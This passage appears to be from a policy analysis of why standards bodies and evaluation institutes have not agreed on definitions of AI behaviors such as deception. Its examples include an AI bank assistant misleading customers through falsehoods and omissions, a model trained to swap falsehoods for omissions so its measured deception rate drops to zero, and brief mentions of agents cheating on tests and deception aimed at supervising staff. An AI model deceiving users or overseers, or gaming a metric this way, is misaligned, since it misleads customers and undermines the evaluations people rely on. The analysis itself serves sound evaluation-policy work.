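An explicit definition has to connect the concept to something a scorer can observe. To measure text that demeans social groups, for example, Wallach and colleagues suggest counting specific patterns, such as comparing a group to animals or to a disease. People from those groups could then point out a missing pattern without knowing anything about machine learning. In one real case, the missing pattern was calling people with disabilities "inspirational". Similarly, if a definition of deception covered only false statements, a bank's customers might point out that the assistant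 had never told them about a monthly charge.

Wallach and colleagues also apply the argument to capabilities. Education researchers dispute what "mathematical reasoning" means, and different benchmarks start from different definitions. Disputed concepts don't prevent agreement by themselves, since capabilities still have shared terms. People can use a mathematics benchmark without settling what reasoning is, because they can check each answer. Immature concepts seem to delay agreement most when scorers have no such check.

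Another difficulty with this explanation is that an immature concept can still be defined. The European Commission defined deception in 2025, when the concept was as unsettled as it is now. Its definition would count some honest mistakes as deception, a flaw one would expect in an immature concept.

### Whether to define terms before anyone can measure them

Standards bodies could respond to an immature concept by waiting for better measures or by writing a definition that helps researchers develop them.

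**The case for waiting** is strongest for documents that are hard to change. NIST looks for zero-draft topics that have a "science-backed body of work" and are "mature enough for standardization". Once SC 42 has approved a definition, other standards may adopt it and laws may refer to it. An amendment can take more than three years, so a bad definition of deception could stay in use long after researchers had found a better one.

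Developers might also train their models to do well on a common definition. Suppose SC 42 adopted the rule of the hypothetical Laboratory A, which counts only knowing falsehoods as deception, and a developer trained its model until it replaced all 20 of its falsehoods with misleading omissions. The reported deception rate would fall from 2% to zero, but the model would still mislead users in 80 of the 1,000 transcripts. With a common definition, this would look like progress across the whole industry.

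The case for defining terms early is that nobody can check whether a test is valid without knowing what it is supposed to measure. One standard check is whether two tests of the same concept give similar results. Another is whether a test's results differ enough from those of tests of something else. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts both checks to 56 AI benchmarks. As Wallach and colleagues point out, if two tests use the same definition and give different results, the problem is in how one of them applies it. If they use different definitions, the difference in results could come from the definitions, the procedures, or both.

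In the Network's first joint test, the institutes got different mathematics scores, and they could trace the difference to software because they agreed on the right answers. If they had been testing for deception and had defined it differently, they would not have known whether different scores came from the software or the definitions.

Bean and colleagues also recommend stating a definition when experts disagree about a concept, so that readers can interpret the result. They suggest that specifying what the concept excludes may help. For example, an evaluator who can't fully define deception could still state that repeating an outdated tax rate in good faith doesn't count.

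Defining terms early seems better for drafts, briefs and guidance, and waiting seems better for voted standards. Wallach and colleagues expect evaluators to revise a definition once they learn what is feasible and affordable to measure, which is easy in a brief labeled "preliminary" but hard in an International Standard. SC 42 has reason to be cautious about locking in a bad definition, but that risk doesn't explain why the Forum and the Network have left deception undefined.

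The argument for early definitions has limited support so far. Wallach and colleagues' position paper relies on examples rather than a trial. Nobody appears to have tested whether evaluators given an explicit definition of deception agree more closely in their scores than evaluators without one. Wallach and colleagues also acknowledge that adopting their framework would take a lot of work, though they say the same of any improvement.

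### People who need different distinctions

People may also disagree about terms because they need them for different decisions. According to Xia and Zhu, AI researchers focus on models and their alignment, software engineers on the quality of whole systems, and governance specialists on risks and effects on society. Each group has reason to keep a vocabulary that suits its own work.

Suppose four people examine the same 1,000 conversations between a bank's assistant and its customers. The assistant knowingly says something false in 20 of them, leaves out an important fact in 60 and makes an honest mistake in 30.

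| Who is counting | What they need to decide | What they count | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A buyer (procurement) | Whether customers can rely on the assistant | Every conversation that leaves a customer misinformed | 11% |
| An inspector (conformity assessment) | Whether the assistant meets a written standard | Every false statement, because inspectors can check it against the bank's terms | 5% |
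| A researcher | Why models deceive people | Knowing falsehoods only | 2% |
| A developer (release decision) | Whether the model deceives the staff who supervise it | Deception aimed at the developer | 0% |

All four are reasonable. The buyer doesn't care whether the assistant knew its answer was wrong, because the customer pays the fee either way. Mixing lies with mistakes would hide what the researcher is studying. The developer would learn almost nothing from these conversations and would need a different test.

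Wallach and colleagues support this explanation in principle. They argue that a test is valid only for a particular purpose and population, so evaluators have to check it again whenever they use it for something else. The bank's test might work well for the buyer but be useless for the developer.

However, a difference in purpose is a better reason to report different totals than to use different terms. The four could agree on names for the 20 falsehoods, 60 omissions and 30 mistakes, and each could then add up the categories that mattered for its purpose. SC 42's testing document already does something similar with "validation" and "validation data".

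Differences in purpose do not seem to be the main obstacle, because groups that share a purpose have also been slow to agree. The Forum's six members all have to decide whether to release advanced models, and they have published detailed categories for biology but none for deception rates. Anthropic and OpenAI also shared a purpose when they tested each other's models in 2025, but their main categories had little in common.

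A difference in purpose better explains the trouble with general words. "Evaluation" can mean a set of questions to a tester and a whole decision process to a software buyer. But this difference can be overcome. In 2024, Xia and Zhu, with two colleagues, wrote a glossary for all three professions that made "evaluation" the broadest term, with testing, verification and validation under it. NIST used the same arrangement in its outline a year later. The 2024 glossary has an entry for capability evaluation but none for propensity evaluation, even though the four researchers did not need a vote to approve it.

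### New names and new mandates

Four of the organizations that work on these terms dropped the word "safety" from their names between February 2025 and May 2026.

| Date | Old name | New name |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February 2025 | UK AI Safety Institute | UK AI Security Institute |
| 3 June 2025 | US AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
| December 2025 | International Network of AI Safety Institutes | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science |
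| 29 May 2026 | AI Safety Institute Consortium | NIST AI Consortium |

#### What the governments said

The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said that the institute's new name would reflect a focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks and fraud. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. But Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, also said that its work "won't change".

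Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that other parts of his department were dealing with bias. He also wrote that risks might come from AI models themselves, as well as from people who misuse them, and that the country must not ignore this. By his account, the British mandate moved away from bias but could still cover deception and resistance to control.

The American change was broader. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the institute would become a center for standards and innovation, and that its evaluations would focus on risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Lutnick said that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

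The Department of Commerce's statement on CAISI includes "covert, malicious behavior" among the institute's tasks, which is fairly close to deception. But the phrase appears in a task about adversaries' AI systems and the danger of foreign influence. The statement lists no equivalent task for covert behavior that an American model develops on its own.

The Network described its name change as a matter of scientific focus. The British government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, linked the new name to "evolving priorities" and the need for measurement to keep up with AI. NIST described its own aims in the Network more politically, saying that CAISI took part to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. Members with different political aims might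 agree on how to calculate a confidence interval but find it harder to agree on what counts as harmful manipulation.

NIST renamed its consortium to match a wider scope that includes innovation and the adoption of American AI. It also said some previous work would continue. One of the consortium's six task groups restarts earlier work on chemical and biological security, and another deals with misinformation, leaks of sensitive information and faulty reasoning in language models. None of the six group descriptions includes deception, sycophancy or resistance to shutdown.

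#### Whether the work changed

Commentators disagreed about what the renaming of the American institute meant. Carvao (2025) argued that it marked a move from reducing long-term risks toward innovation, speed and global competition. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, described the institute as continuing its core mission under a new name.

There is some evidence for each view. The published priorities did change, and they favor dangerous capabilities over alignment behaviors. But CAISI and NIST have both worked on subjects close to alignment. CAISI went on to study how agents cheat on tests, and NIST helped define the "SI control incident" in October 2026.

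The timing is a stronger objection to the idea that changes in mandate caused the gap. The Forum published its general taxonomy, which had no category for deception rates, two months before the first renaming. The institutes also planned and ran their first joint test before any renaming, in late 2024, and chose mathematics and reading rather than deception or sycophancy. Changes in mandate therefore can't have created the gap, though they may have kept it open, especially in the United States.

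Renaming can also cause confusion, even when the work stays the same. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an executive order on 29 September 2026 that replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that agencies must use the new term in most official documents, but that for now it has the same legal meaning as the old one. A presidential adviser had 60 days to propose a new definition, which only Congress can put into law.

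By 20 October, NIST was inviting organizations to help build "a measurement science for super intelligence" on a page whose title still referred to the NIST AI Consortium. AI researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people. A reader from another country might assume that an "SI control incident" involves such a system, when it could involve an ordinary coding agent. SC 42's vocabulary defines "AI system", so NIST would also have to decide which term to use in any text it wants SC 42 to adopt.

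### Companies' incentives and secrecy

Shared definitions would make companies easier to compare, which some of them might not want. This explanation is plausible, but it relies more on inference than the others do.

**There are documented limits on what participants can share.** NIST warns that it will take "appropriate action" against consortium members who go beyond the public statement it allows them. It gives the complete list of the consortium's activities, goals and outcomes only to members. These limits don't stop members from agreeing among themselves, and privacy might help them speak frankly.

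Evaluators also have good reasons to keep test questions private. Bean and colleagues recommend holding back some items so that models can't memorize the answers in training. In biology, a detailed question about a pathogen could itself help an attacker.

Secrecy is unlikely to be the main obstacle, because biology, where it should hinder agreement most, has one of the most detailed vocabularies. Evaluators can publish a definition while keeping their test items secret. For example, they can explain that misleading omissions count as deception without publishing any test conversations.

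Competition law is a weak explanation for the missing definitions, and any effect it has had is an inference. Competition authorities can object when rival companies agree to limit how they compete, so the Forum's six members might have to defend in court an agreement on release dates or a maximum amount of testing. A shared definition of deception is much less risky, because each company could still decide how much to test and what to release. The members have also agreed on terms for biology, and they have no obvious reason under competition law to treat deception differently. The law might still make companies cautious about joint rules with penalties.

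**Developers may also resist a wider rule because it would make them look worse in comparisons.** This is also an inference, though a more convincing one. Suppose a developer reports a deception rate of 2% under the narrow rule, and the same model would score 8% under the wider rule. If the developer switched, competitors that kept the narrow rule would look more honest, so no company would want to switch first. They would all benefit from a common rule only if they switched together, and the company whose model produced the most misleading omissions would have reason to object.

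California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk may also slow agreement, because a claim that uses a precise definition is easier to disprove than a vague one. It is unclear whether any company has chosen its words for this reason.

A similar but weaker incentive exists for capabilities. High cybersecurity scores can alarm regulators, but they also impress customers who want help defending their networks, whereas high deception scores would appeal to few customers.

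Some companies have not behaved as this explanation predicts. Anthropic and OpenAI published unflattering results about each other's models in 2025, so they accepted some embarrassment, but they did not accept a common scale. TechNet's request for a library of mathematically defined metrics also counts against the explanation, but only weakly, because companies could still choose which metric to use.

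### Ranking the explanations

The ranking below reflects how much evidence supports each explanation. An explanation near the bottom could still turn out to be important.

| Rank | Explanation | State of the evidence | Does it affect behaviors more than capabilities? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Immature concepts | Contested definitions are well documented; their effect on standards is partly inferred | Yes |
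| 2 | Slow procedure | Well documented for SC 42; fails to explain the Forum and the Network | No |
| 3 | Different purposes | Differences in usage are documented; the delay they cause is mostly inferred | Slightly |
| 4 | Changed mandates | Names, dates and stated reasons are documented; the effect on definitions is inferred | Yes, mainly in the United States since June 2025 |
| 5 | Incentives and secrecy | Limits on disclosure are documented; companies' motives are inferred | Probably for fear of comparison; no clear difference for secrecy or competition law |

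Immature concepts are a more important cause of delay than procedure because they help explain both why agreement has been slow in general and why it has been slower for terms that describe behaviors. They also affect bodies with very different rules, including an industry group that can publish in five months. Procedural delays are the easiest to date, but they do not explain the extra delay for behavior terms, since procedure would slow a definition of "large language model" as much as a definition of "deception".

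Different purposes rank third among the causes because they explain the confusion over "evaluation" fairly well but do little to explain why six developers with similar decisions to make have no shared category for deception. Changed mandates rank lower because shared terms were already missing before the mandates changed. Changed mandates would probably rank above different purposes if the ranking covered only American work since June 2025.

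The causes can reinforce each other. NIST looks for topics mature enough to standardize, so an immature concept may never enter the procedure. Without a public draft, researchers have no common definition to test, and the concept stays immature. A change in mandate can add to the delay. The consortium that includes NIST's task group on TEVV announced its new scope in May 2026 and didn't expect to resume work in earnest until August.

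The European Commission's definition of deception is the main reason not to blame the slow agreement too heavily on immature concepts. The concept was as unsettled for the Commission as for everyone else, but the Commission needed a definition for a code that developers could use to show compliance with a law. None of the four bodies had a comparable need to define deception, which probably made it easier for them to begin with terms their members already agreed on.
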